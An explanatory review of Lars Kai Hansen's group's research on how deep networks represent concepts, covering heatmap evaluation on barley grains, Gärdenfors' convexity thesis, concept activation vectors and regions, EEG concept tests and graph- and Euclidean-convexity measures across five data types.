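# Lars Kai Hansen's research on concepts in deep networks

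## What does Hansen's group want to explain, and why in terms of concepts?

Lars Kai Hansen is a professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), where he heads the Section for Cognitive Systems. Much of his work is in explainable AI, which tries to find out how a trained computer model arrives at its answers and explain it in terms people can follow. The models he studies are deep networks, programs that pass an image, a sound or a text through many stages of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the millions of numbers that govern this arithmetic. Because programmers don't choose these numbers, they can't tell what the network has learned by reading them. Hansen and his students try to describe what it has learned in terms of concepts. They ask whether the network represents something like the human concept "cat", what shape that representation has, and how closely it resembles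 the concept people use.

Hansen trained as a physicist in Copenhagen and came to DTU in 1990. According to DTU's profile page *Lars Kai Hansen*, he introduced ensemble methods, which combine the answers of several models, and in the 1990s did the first work on decoding the state of a person's brain from PET and fMRI scans. He also developed ways to visualise what a brain-imaging model had learned and to measure its uncertainty. He called for both again in an interview with Busch (2025), in *Inside an AI mind*, saying that an analysis should show what a network has learned, how well it has learned it, where in the network the learning sits, and how certain the result is.

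The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish research funder, supports Hansen's current project, "Cognitive Spaces – Next generation explainability". DTU announced the grant in October 2022 in *Lars Kai Hansen receives NNF Data Science Distinguished Investigator Grant*. *Cognitive spaces*, the foundation's short description of the project, says that research on explanation has neglected communication. For example, an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a doctor. The project therefore aims to tie a network's internals to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store human knowledge as links between things ("a cat is a mammal"), and to phrase explanations in the language of a given group of users. The main use case is EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, which the project aims to caption in real time.

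Lenka Tětková is first author on much of the concept research. She did her doctorate under Hansen and is now a postdoctoral researcher in his section.

### Inside a network that recognises cats

A network that recognises cats in photographs takes in each photograph as a long list of pixel values. The first layer computes a new list of numbers from it, the second layer computes another from that, and so on. The list that a layer produces for a photograph is the photograph's representation at that layer. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) examines an image model with twelve such layers after the initial encoding, in which each representation has 768 numbers.

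Those 768 numbers can serve as coordinates, so that each photograph becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the latent space of that layer. Distances and straight lines work there much as they do on paper, so we can ask whether the photographs of cats lie close together.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large collection of data, often without human labels. A language model, for instance, learns to fill in words that have been masked out of a text. In fine-tuning, an engineer trains the pretrained network further on a specific task. For example, the engineer might give an image network photographs labeled "cat" and "not cat" and adjust all its layers until it classifies them correctly.

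An engineer can test what a network learned in pretraining, with less computation than fine-tuning, by leaving the network unchanged and training only a simple classifier, called a probe, on its representations. If the probe can pick out the cats, the representations already contained the information needed to do so before anyone supplied a label. Tětková and her co-authors did this with a network pretrained on images of eight types of blood cell. A probe classified 85.3% of the images correctly, and fine-tuning the whole network raised the figure to 93.5%. The points that a model assigns to "cat", whether through a probe or after fine-tuning, make up its decision region for cats.

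### Important pixels or concepts

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer. For a cat, the ears and whiskers might light up. Hansen's group has used heatmaps for years and knows their weaknesses. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) tested them on a harder case, photographs of single barley grains, in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, a PLOS One study with the Danish instrument maker FOSS. One network had to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection, and another had to detect "skinned" grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both defects lower the price of a load. The networks classified 96.23% and 95.78% of test images correctly, but it was unclear which features of the images they used.

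The team compared thirteen heatmap methods on twelve measures of quality, but had no correct answers to check the heatmaps against. It is unclear, for example, whether an expert should mark the bare patch on a skinned grain or its edge. A grain with fusarium often looks unhealthy all over, and grain inspectors judge it as a whole, sometimes by comparing it with others from the same pile. One annotator nevertheless marked the telltale areas in 173 images of fusarium and 145 of skinned grains, keeping to cases that seemed obvious. The researchers then replaced the marked pixels with the image's average colour and measured how far the network's confidence fell, on a scale where a higher score means a steeper fall. The human markings scored 0.499 for skinned grains but only 0.180 for fusarium, so the fusarium network relied mostly on something other than what the annotator had marked. The researchers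 suspect that infected grains often have other diseases too, which would give the network other signs to use.

The heatmaps also depend on settings that a user never sees. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backwards through the layers to the pixels, needs a rule for each type of layer. One set of rules ranked first overall for both defects, while another ranked thirteenth out of fourteen for skinned grains (the fourteenth entry was an average of all the heatmaps). Occlusion, which covers small patches of the image in turn and records the change in the output, ranked third for skinned grains but close to the bottom for fusarium.

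The way a heatmap is drawn can also mislead. A colour image yields three values per pixel, and if the software keeps only the largest by absolute value and drops its sign, evidence against a disease looks like evidence for it. Stretching every heatmap to the full range of colours makes a faint result look as strong as a clear one.

Tětková and colleagues still recommend heatmaps, made with the rules that did best in their comparison for these grains and this type of network, and tell anyone with other data to repeat the whole comparison. They also mention a way to manage without the missing expert outlines of the disease on each grain. An expert could instead collect example images of pink fusarium to represent the concept. A researcher could then test how the network as a whole treats that concept, for instance by looking for a direction in latent space that separates the examples from other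 images (a concept activation vector). The grain study did not try this. It would suit the aims of Cognitive Spaces because it would explain the network using the inspector's own term, "pink fusarium", rather than a patch of red pixels. But it requires an account of what a concept is and what it would look like inside a network.

### Gärdenfors' conceptual spaces

Hansen's group takes that account from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. In his theory, people's concepts have a geometry. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so each shade is a point in a space with those three dimensions. The further apart two points are, the less alike the shades seem. A property such as "red" is a region of this space. An object concept such as "cat" combines regions from several spaces, such as shape, colour and sound, with weights for how much each space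 counts and information about how the regions are correlated.

Most conceivable regions would make very odd concepts. Gärdenfors argues that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn with little teaching, occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent or a ring is not.

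Tětková and colleagues collect four reasons from the literature why concepts should form convex regions. Convexity lets a learner generalise by interpolation. Someone who knows that two rather different animals are both cats can count everything in between as a cat too. Convexity also follows from a simple way of sorting things. Suppose people remember one typical example, a prototype, for each concept and assign every new thing to the nearest prototype. The points nearer to the typical cat than to the typical dog then fill one side of a flat boundary. The cat region is the overlap of all such half-spaces, one for each rival concept, and an overlap of convex sets is always convex.

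The same fact about overlaps helps with learning from few examples, because a person who has the regions for "black" and "cat" already has a convex region for "black cat". This does not work for "or", since the regions for cats and lorries do not form a convex region together. Finally, Gärdenfors and his co-workers argue that convex regions help two speakers agree on a word's meaning.

José Hernández-Conde disputes this in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Synthese, 2017), where he found none of the arguments for convexity compelling. His best point concerns prototypes. If a thing counts as a cat because it resembles the typical cat, then anything between it and the typical cat should count as well. That makes the region star-shaped, meaning that straight lines from one central point to any other point in the region stay inside it. Convexity requires the line between any two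 cats to stay inside, which doesn't follow from prototypes alone. It doesn't follow from economy of memory either, because a person who stores only prototypes saves just as much effort whether or not the resulting regions are convex.

The argument from flat boundaries also needs a particular measure of distance. Psychologists commonly write the distance between two things $A$ and $B$ as

$$d(A,B)=\Big(\sum_i |a_i-b_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

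where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their values on dimension $i$. With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. With $p=1$ it is city-block distance, which adds up the differences as if one had to walk along streets, and which psychologists use for dimensions that people judge separately. Under city-block distance the boundary can bend. Put one prototype at (0, 0) and a rival at (4, 8). The point (0, 5) is 5 steps from the first and 7 from the rival, and the point (8, 1) is 9 steps from the first and 11 from the rival, so both belong to the first concept. Halfway between them lies (4, 3), which is 7 steps from the first prototype and only 5 from the rival. The region is not convex. Hernández-Conde adds that Euclidean distance is no safeguard if some concepts pull harder than others, say because people have met more examples of them.

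He offers counterexamples too. The outline of an apple has a dent in it, and swans are white or black but not grey.

Gärdenfors (2019) replies in *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces*. An earlier draft, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, sets out the reasoning. He grants that prototypes guarantee only star-shaped regions and that other distance measures can break convexity. He denies that this matters, because he meant convexity as a prediction that could turn out false, not as something that must hold, and he thinks a theory is better for making risky predictions. He argues that the apple example confuses the fruit with the space of possible shapes, where the claim is that any shape between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape. He also argues that colour does not determine what a swan is, since people would call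 a yellow bird a swan if it were otherwise just like one.

The answer about apples seems right, though Gärdenfors admits that nobody can test the prediction directly until someone specifies the space of shapes. The answer about swans is less satisfying, because if defenders of the theory may set aside any dimension on which a concept splits in two, the prediction becomes harder to refute, and its strength was supposed to be that it could be refuted. Hernández-Conde's complaint that the evidence comes mainly from perception, especially colour, is also still valid. Gärdenfors replies that other domains remain to be tested.

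This matters for the work at DTU because its comparison of people and machines depends on claims about both. Hansen told Busch of a long tradition in cognitive science "showing that humans organise concepts in convex regions", which is a stronger claim than Gärdenfors himself makes in the reply. Jensen (2025), in DTU's own account of the research, writes more cautiously that researchers have long modelled human concepts as convex regions. The concepts being compared also differ in structure. Gärdenfors' "cat" is a bundle of regions in several spaces whose dimensions have a meaning, whereas a network's "cat" is one region in a single latent space whose 768 dimensions need not mean anything. Convex regions in a network would therefore be an interesting fact about networks, but would not by themselves establish that networks and people form concepts in the same way.

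### Shared concepts and shared values

Researchers in this field often speak of "alignment", a word with two meanings that are easily confused. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. For example, if people find a cat more like a lion than like a lorry, and a network's representation of the cat is correspondingly closer to that of the lion, the network is to that extent aligned with people. Value alignment is the much larger goal of building AI systems that act in accordance with human values. Sorting photographs of animals exactly as people do involves no choice that anyone could call good or bad, so it doesn't show that a network is aligned in this second sense.

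In the opening of their 2023 preprint, Tětková and colleagues call representational alignment "a first step towards a greater goal of understanding value alignment". They do not argue for this claim there, and their experiments do not measure values. Other researchers have looked for a connection between representational alignment and value alignment.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine Alice, who prefers the local bakery to a fast-food chain. She could reach the bakery by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is open, so she buys her coffee at the chain. An observer who assumes that Alice sees the city as it is will conclude that she likes fast food. The researchers recreated this situation in simple mazes. A program that inferred only Alice's preferences was confident but wrong about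 them, while one that also inferred how she understood the maze got them right. This is good evidence that a machine can misread people's values if it ignores their concepts, but it gives no reason to think that a machine with those concepts will act in line with those values.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, come closer to a positive result. Their programs had to learn which of 50 described actions people find morally acceptable. At each of 1,000 steps, a program chose from ten of the actions and received a reward based on human moral ratings. The researchers set in advance how similar the actions were to one another in each program's representations. The closer those similarities were to human judgements, the fewer bad actions the program took while learning, and the better it did on actions it had not seen.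 This is because a program that groups stealing sweets with other harmful acts needs only one penalty to avoid them all. But the values still came from people's ratings. Human-like representations only made them easier to learn, and Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful "although not sufficient".

Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that behaviour depends both on a system's representations and on how it maps them to outputs, so two systems with the same representations can still act differently. They claim no more than a hint of a possible benefit for value alignment. Convexity's link to alignment is even less direct, because the programs in the moral-learning experiment differed in their similarity judgements, and nobody measured whether their concepts formed convex regions.

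## How can a concept that a person names be found inside a network?

To compare a network's concept of "striped" with a person's, researchers must first find it among the network's numbers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one way to do this, the concept activation vector (CAV). The barley researchers suggested using CAVs but did not try them.

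### From examples to a score

Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. We collect one set of striped images and one set of random images, feed both to the network, and record every image's representation at one layer. Then we train a linear classifier, the simplest kind of probe, to separate the two sets of representations. Its boundary is a straight line if the latent space has two dimensions, and a flat surface if it has more. The CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side.

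We can do this by hand for a layer with two numbers. Suppose the striped images lie at (4, 5) and (6, 5) and the random ones at (1, 1) and (0, 1). The closest points in the two sets are (1, 1) and (4, 5), and the step between them is (3, 4), which has length 5. A classifier that puts its boundary across the middle of this gap gives the CAV $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Next we ask whether a small step along this arrow would raise the network's output for "zebra". For a photograph $x$ with representation $f(x)$, the answer is the directional derivative

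$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns the representation into the zebra output, and the gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast that output rises with each number in the representation. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, 1), its sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Say three more zebra photographs have gradients of (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their sensitivities are 1.1, 0.2 and −0.2.

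The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's photographs with positive sensitivity, here three out of four, or 0.75. Only the sign counts, so the photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 contributes as much as the one with 2.0.

The last step is a significance test, which is needed because any two sets of images yield some CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. A direction unrelated to zebras should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. A score reliably below 0.5 means that the concept counts against the class. In one network, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer, but this test eliminated it.

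Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer by training networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of them wrong, written into the images. They then removed the captions and measured how well each network could still classify the pictures, which showed how much it relied on the picture and the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from heatmaps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

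That is good evidence for TCAV, though few real concepts are as easy to tell apart as a picture and its caption. A CAV may also capture something other than what the user had in mind, because it points towards whatever distinguishes the examples from the random images. When Kim and colleagues used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because chief executives wear suits.

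### When no straight boundary will do

Sometimes no flat boundary separates a concept's examples from the rest. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that sorts tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the tigers are at (0, 0), the zebras at (2, 2), the lions at (0, 2) and the cows at (2, 0), a straight line can cut off any one species, so the network can tell the four apart. But no line can separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones, because the point (1, 1) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.

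Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the arrow with a concept activation region (CAR). Every striped example raises a density around itself and every plain example lowers it:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, p_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, q_n)$$

Here $h$ is any point in latent space, $p_n$ and $q_n$ are the representations of the striped and the plain examples, and $\kappa$ is a function that shrinks with distance. With one example per species and $\kappa = e^{-d^2}$ for distance $d$, the density is about 0.48 at the tigers' corner and −0.48 at the lions'. The density is positive only in two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a classifier with a curved boundary, which finds a similar region without comparing each new point with every example.

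A region has no single direction to step in, so it needs a new score. The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region, for instance 0.9 if 90 out of 100 zebra photographs do. TCAR differs from TCAV because a network might represent the stripes of every zebra without using them to recognise zebras. TCAR would then be high, but TCAV might not be.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV in a network that identifies bird species. They correlated both scores with the share of each species that has a feature according to human annotators. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, which even linked American crows with yellow wings. But the annotators recorded which features the birds have, which is what TCAR measures, so we can't tell from this comparison which score better captures what the network uses. More persuasively, TCAR's curved classifiers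 were also substantially more accurate on new examples than TCAV's linear ones, especially in late layers.

### Concepts in brain signals

Hansen's group applied TCAV to EEG, the main use case of the Cognitive Spaces project. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) used BENDR, a network pretrained on unlabelled recordings from Temple University Hospital. They fine-tuned one version to detect seizures and another to tell whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or the right fist. Accuracy was 73% for seizures and 83% for fists, averaged over the two classes in each task so that guessing gives 50%.

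What counts as a concept is less obvious in an EEG than in a photograph, and the researchers tried two definitions. The first used events that experts had already labelled, such as eye movements or the periodic discharges associated with epilepsy.

The second, which was new, combined a brain area with a frequency band, as in "alpha activity in the right motor cortex" (alpha waves have 8 to 12 cycles per second). The team cut about 70 hours of resting EEG into four-second windows and estimated from the scalp signals how strong each band was in 23 areas of each hemisphere. For each band, they assigned each window to the area that deviated most from its own average in that session, relative to its usual variation, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They used the size of the deviation and ignored its direction, so a window of "alpha activity" may contain unusually little alpha. They did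 this deliberately, because alpha normally falls when an area becomes active.

The sanity checks gave the expected results. In the fist network, recordings of left-fist movement counted for "left fist" and recordings of right-fist movement counted against it. Eye movements, which disturb the signal, also counted against it.

Madsen and colleagues then tested the seizure network at five points between its input and its output. Periodic discharges, whether confined to certain areas or present in most of the brain, counted in favour of "seizure" at nearly all five. Another epileptic pattern, the spike and slow wave, did so only at the first.

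For "left fist", the alpha concept for the right hemisphere's motor and touch areas scored above 0.5 at all five points. The concept for the same areas on the left scored below 0.5 or showed no significant effect. This fits the anatomy, because the right hemisphere controls the left hand. The concept for the primary visual cortex showed no significant effect on either side.

These results make it plausible that both networks use signals a neurologist would recognise. However, the team chose its rule for assigning windows to areas from several candidates, partly by how well each showed left-right differences in the fist recordings, so finding such a difference in a network trained on those recordings is a little less impressive.

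The other, more general reason is that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random numbers in place of trained ones, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to pictures of people.) Madsen and colleagues compared their concepts with random stretches of EEG, but they did not compare their networks with untrained ones. Doing so would show how much of the pattern is due to training.

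### Choosing examples with a knowledge graph

All these methods depend on the examples, and collecting them is laborious. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (2024), Tětková, Scheidt, Hansen and colleagues let the user pick a concept from a knowledge graph and had a program fetch the examples. They mainly used WordNet, a database in which linguists have arranged more than 100,000 word meanings by kind, and Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia.

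A user who types "house" first chooses among a building, a television drama, a genre of dance music and the lower house of the United States Congress. The program then shows sample images. If these are not what the user had in mind, they can move up the graph to "building" or down to "cottage" or "tree house". They can also add sub-concepts to make the set more varied. Once the user is satisfied, the program collects images from Wikimedia Commons or sentences from Wikipedia. It found 31,158 images for "cat", compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard hand-labelled collection.

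Tětková and colleagues tested how stable concept activation vectors (CAVs) are in two image networks (data2vec and ViT) and two language networks (RoBERTa and BERT). They compared CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When they kept the concept but drew new random examples, the similarity averaged between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the network and the concept. When they took the concept's images from Pascal VOC instead of Wikimedia, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.35 in the pretrained data2vec, and to between 0.2 and 0.5 after fine-tuning.

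Even a cosine similarity of 0.15 is more than coincidence, because that of two random arrows in 768 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.1, but it still means the arrows are 81 degrees apart. The Wikimedia CAVs nevertheless classified 65 to 85% of the Pascal VOC images correctly in the later layers of the pretrained network. Many different boundaries can separate cats from other things reasonably well, so other CAVs may be as accurate as the one found. This is a problem for TCAV, which depends on the arrow's exact direction.

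The researchers fairly describe the CAVs as robust to new random examples, but they drew these examples from the same pool each time. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, find that CAVs can depend strongly on the user's rather arbitrary choice of what kind of non-concept examples to use. Before relying on a TCAV score, a user would do well to repeat the test with non-concept examples from another source.

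#### Are apples closer to oranges than to football?

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether the networks group concepts as the knowledge graph does. They computed CAVs for dozens of sub-concepts of sport, fruit and motor vehicle. They then drew triplets in which two sub-concepts belonged together and one did not, such as apple, orange and football, and recorded which two CAVs were most similar. The idea comes from odd-one-out tests with people, but here the right answers came from the knowledge graph. The table shows how often a pair was the most similar when it appeared in a triplet for the pretrained networks.

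| Network | Fruit | Motor vehicle | Sport | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec (images) | 95% | 92% | 63% | 9% |
| ViT (images) | 87% | 91% | 55% | 13% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92% | 94% | 63% | 10% |
| BERT (text) | 92% | 94% | 65% | 10% |

A triplet contains three pairs, so each pair would be chosen one third of the time by chance. All the related groups score well above that, although sport scores much lower than the other two. The researchers suggest that sport is a broader concept. The low figures for unrelated pairs add little information, because they follow largely from the high ones. If the related pair is chosen in 80% of triplets, the two unrelated pairs must average 10% each.

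Tětková and colleagues call this direct evidence of alignment between humans and machines. One objection is that both image networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by WordNet, and the sub-concepts in the test also came from WordNet. ViT even learned to predict ImageNet's labels, which are WordNet entries, so its agreement with WordNet is partly a result of its training.

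The table suggests this is not the whole explanation. The pretrained data2vec was trained without the labels and did at least as well as ViT, and the language networks were not trained on ImageNet at all. How the program gathers examples may matter more. A search for a concept also returns images of its subclasses, so the same picture could serve as an example of both a sport and a variety of that sport, which would make their CAVs similar whatever the network had learned. The result is still decent evidence that networks separate fruit from vehicles, but no people took part, so it can't show whether the similarities in the networks match human judgments.

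### Putting a word to each neuron

A researcher can also start from the numbers inside a network and ask which concept each one stands for. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), another study with Hansen, did this for four vision transformers, a common type of image network. Each had twelve layers, but their pretraining differed. The researchers treated each of the 768 numbers in a layer's output as a neuron and tried to give it a one-word label.

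Dorszewski and colleagues labeled neurons with an existing method called CLIP-Dissect. It shows the network 113,305 images and records which ones give each neuron its highest values. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, estimates how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. The neuron's label is the word that best fits its top images, with a penalty for words that fit almost every image. The researchers kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer.

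Colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer of all four networks. In the supervised network's first layer, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were prominent in the middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones, where there were almost no colours. The number of different labels was under 100 in the early layers and roughly doubled after that.

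Researchers had long known of a similar progression in convolutional networks, an older type whose early layers can combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer, however, can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, so its design doesn't force it to begin with colours.

The team then fine-tuned three of the transformers to recognise either 200 species of birds or eight types of blood cell. Afterwards, the late layers had fewer distinct labels on average. The blood-cell networks gained labels for colours and textures and lost labels for objects, activities and living things. The bird networks also gained labels for colours but, surprisingly, only a few for living things.

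The broad trend from colours to objects is probably sound, since it appears in all four networks and the images that activate late neurons are also more complex. The counts are less reliable. The analysis leaves more than half of the neurons unlabelled, and because each layer has its own cut-off, every layer gets a similar number of labels even if some layers' neurons are harder to interpret than others'. In a user study by CLIP-Dissect's developers, only about 55 to 80% of the labels fitted. Dorszewski and colleagues also used chatbots and their own judgement to sort the words into categories.

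More fundamentally, labelling a neuron with one word means assuming that it stands for one concept. A CAV does not require this assumption because it can combine all 768 numbers. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and rely on the cut-off to remove these neurons.

Some researchers who study language models have recently been more optimistic about single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes. In the technical companion, *Neurons as an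 Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, but that some mix unrelated ones.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron may respond to several unrelated inputs, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the fourth Gospel's author and the password cracker John the Ripper, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it did not mention the name. CLIP-Dissect also describes a neuron by what activates it, so it could miss the neuron's role in the same way.

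The 2026 studies make it more plausible that single neurons have meanings, but they don't settle the question for vision transformers. Tigges and colleagues examined the hidden units in the middle of a layer's computation, whereas Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the layer's outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden units, so it could mix concepts even if every hidden unit represented only one.

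## Do concepts form convex regions in deep networks?

A concept activation region can have any shape, even two separate patches, as in the example of the striped animals. Gärdenfors proposed a stricter condition for natural concepts, that they are convex. To test whether something similar holds in networks, Tětková and colleagues had to measure how close a region is to convex from only a sample of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their 2023 preprint introduces two measures, one based on straight lines and the other on paths through the data.

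### Straight lines and paths through the data

A region $S$ is Euclidean convex if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ in $S$ and any number $t$ between 0 and 1, the point

$$t\,x + (1-t)\,y$$

is also in $S$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, this point travels along the straight line from $y$ to $x$.

To score the class "cat" at one layer, the researchers draw pairs of photographs that the model classifies as cats and place ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair's representations at that layer. These points don't come from photographs, but the later layers can still process them, so the researchers run each one through the rest of the network to see how it is classified. If seven of the ten are classified as "cat", the pair scores 0.7. The class score is the average over all the pairs.

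Tětková told Busch that "straight lines can be misleading in complex spaces". Representations of real photographs may fill only a thin, curved part of latent space. If the photographs of cats lie along a horseshoe, the straight line between its two ends crosses a gap where there are no photographs.

The second measure avoids such gaps by moving only from one data point to another. The researchers link every point to its ten nearest neighbours and set each link's length to the straight-line distance. Then they use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path between two points in the same class, such as two cats. The path's score is the share of points between its ends that belong to the class. If a path has five points between its ends and four of them are cats, it scores 0.8. Two cats that are directly linked score 1, and two with no path between them score 0. The average score across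 pairs is the graph convexity score. A class is fully graph convex if every pair of its points has a shortest path that stays within the class.

A region can be convex in one sense but not the other. The horseshoe of cats is not Euclidean convex, but it is graph convex if the gap is too wide for links to cross. The opposite can happen when a flat boundary separates cats from dogs, if the cats form two clumps far apart and the dogs form a band that passes close to both. Every straight line between two cats stays on the cats' side, so the region is Euclidean convex. But the shortest path between the clumps in the graph runs through the dogs, which lowers the graph score.

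A high graph convexity score therefore means something closer to being in one piece than to being convex in the everyday sense. Tětková and colleagues note on a poster about the work that graph convexity "resembles connectivity".

The choice of ten neighbours seems to matter little, since the team found negligible differences when they tried 3, 5 and 20 on 5,000 images. They also checked for "hubs", points that are neighbours of unusually many others and could distort the paths, and found only mild problems in most domains.

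Any graph score has to be compared with chance. With ten classes of equal size and labels assigned at random, each point along a path has a one in ten chance of belonging to the right class, so the expected score is about 0.1. In the supplement to the 2025 journal version, Tětková and colleagues rescale a score $s$ so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}$$

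With ten classes, a score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfection.

### Why the last layer proves nothing

In one place, Euclidean convexity is guaranteed. Most classifiers end with a linear layer followed by softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. From the last representation $z$, the linear layer computes a score for each class $k$,

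$$a_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

where training has set the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. This does not change the order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability.

Now take two points $x$ and $y$ that the model both calls "cat", and a point $z = t\,x + (1-t)\,y$ between them. Because the scores are linear, each score at $z$ is the same mixture of the scores at $x$ and $y$:

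$$a_k(z) = t\,a_k(x) + (1-t)\,a_k(y)$$

The "cat" score is higher than the "dog" score at both ends, so a mixture of the two cat scores must be higher than the same mixture of the two dog scores. For example, if the cat and dog scores are 5 and 2 at one end and 3 and 1 at the other, they are 4 and 1.5 at the midpoint. The same is true for every other class, so $z$ is also in the cat region, and the region is convex.

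The proof does not depend on what the network has learned and would hold even for random weights, so a Euclidean score of 1 in the last layer is not evidence about concepts. Only the earlier layers and the graph measure can provide such evidence. Even in the earlier layers, part of a rise in the Euclidean score is expected, because the score has to reach 1 in the last layer.

### Changes of coordinates

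The numbers in a representation are partly arbitrary. An engineer could rotate or stretch a layer's latent space and adjust the next layer to undo the change, and the network's outputs would stay the same. A property that vanished under such a change would be weak evidence about what the network has learned.

Tětková and colleagues prove that every invertible affine transformation preserves Euclidean convexity, because these transformations keep straight lines straight. They include shifts, rotations and stretching some dimensions more than others. The proof for graph convexity covers only transformations that preserve all distances, such as rotations, or multiply them all by the same factor. If one of the 768 dimensions is stretched a hundredfold, different points become neighbours and the graph convexity score can change. Graph convexity therefore depends more on the network's coordinates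 than Euclidean convexity does, although it handles curved data better.

### Five kinds of data

The experiments used five networks, all with self-supervised pretraining. To find the decision regions of a pretrained network, the team trained a linear probe on its last layer and then used the probe's predictions as labels in every layer. They repeated the measurements after fine-tuning.

| Data | Network | Labelled examples | Classes | Probe accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Graph score with random labels |
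|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.001 |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 30,000 recordings of spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| Text | RoBERTa | about 18,000 newsgroup posts, by topic | 20 | 60% | 69% | 0.05 |
| Wrist-worn motion sensors | a convolutional network (ResNet) | recordings of 152 people | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 0.25 |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 17,092 microscope images | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 0.13 |

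The four classes for the motion sensors are sleep, sedentary behaviour, light activity, and moderate to vigorous activity.

The graph scores were well above the random baseline in all five domains, before and after fine-tuning. Both kinds of convexity generally rose with depth and with fine-tuning. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 0.784 in the pretrained network and at 0.989 in the fine-tuned one. For the motion sensors, the pretrained network's Euclidean score rose from about 0.8 to 1, the guaranteed value.

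The pretrained text network was a partial exception. Its graph score stayed roughly level across layers, while its Euclidean score rose steeply in the second half. The preprint attributes this to decision regions whose data fall into disconnected groups, like the two clumps of cats. Such groups may also explain why the motion network's graph score stayed below 1 in the last layer even after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned text network, some newsgroup topics are so closely related that the shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through posts on another.

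Across classes, the correlation between the two scores was 0.57, which suggests that the two measures are related but pick up different things.

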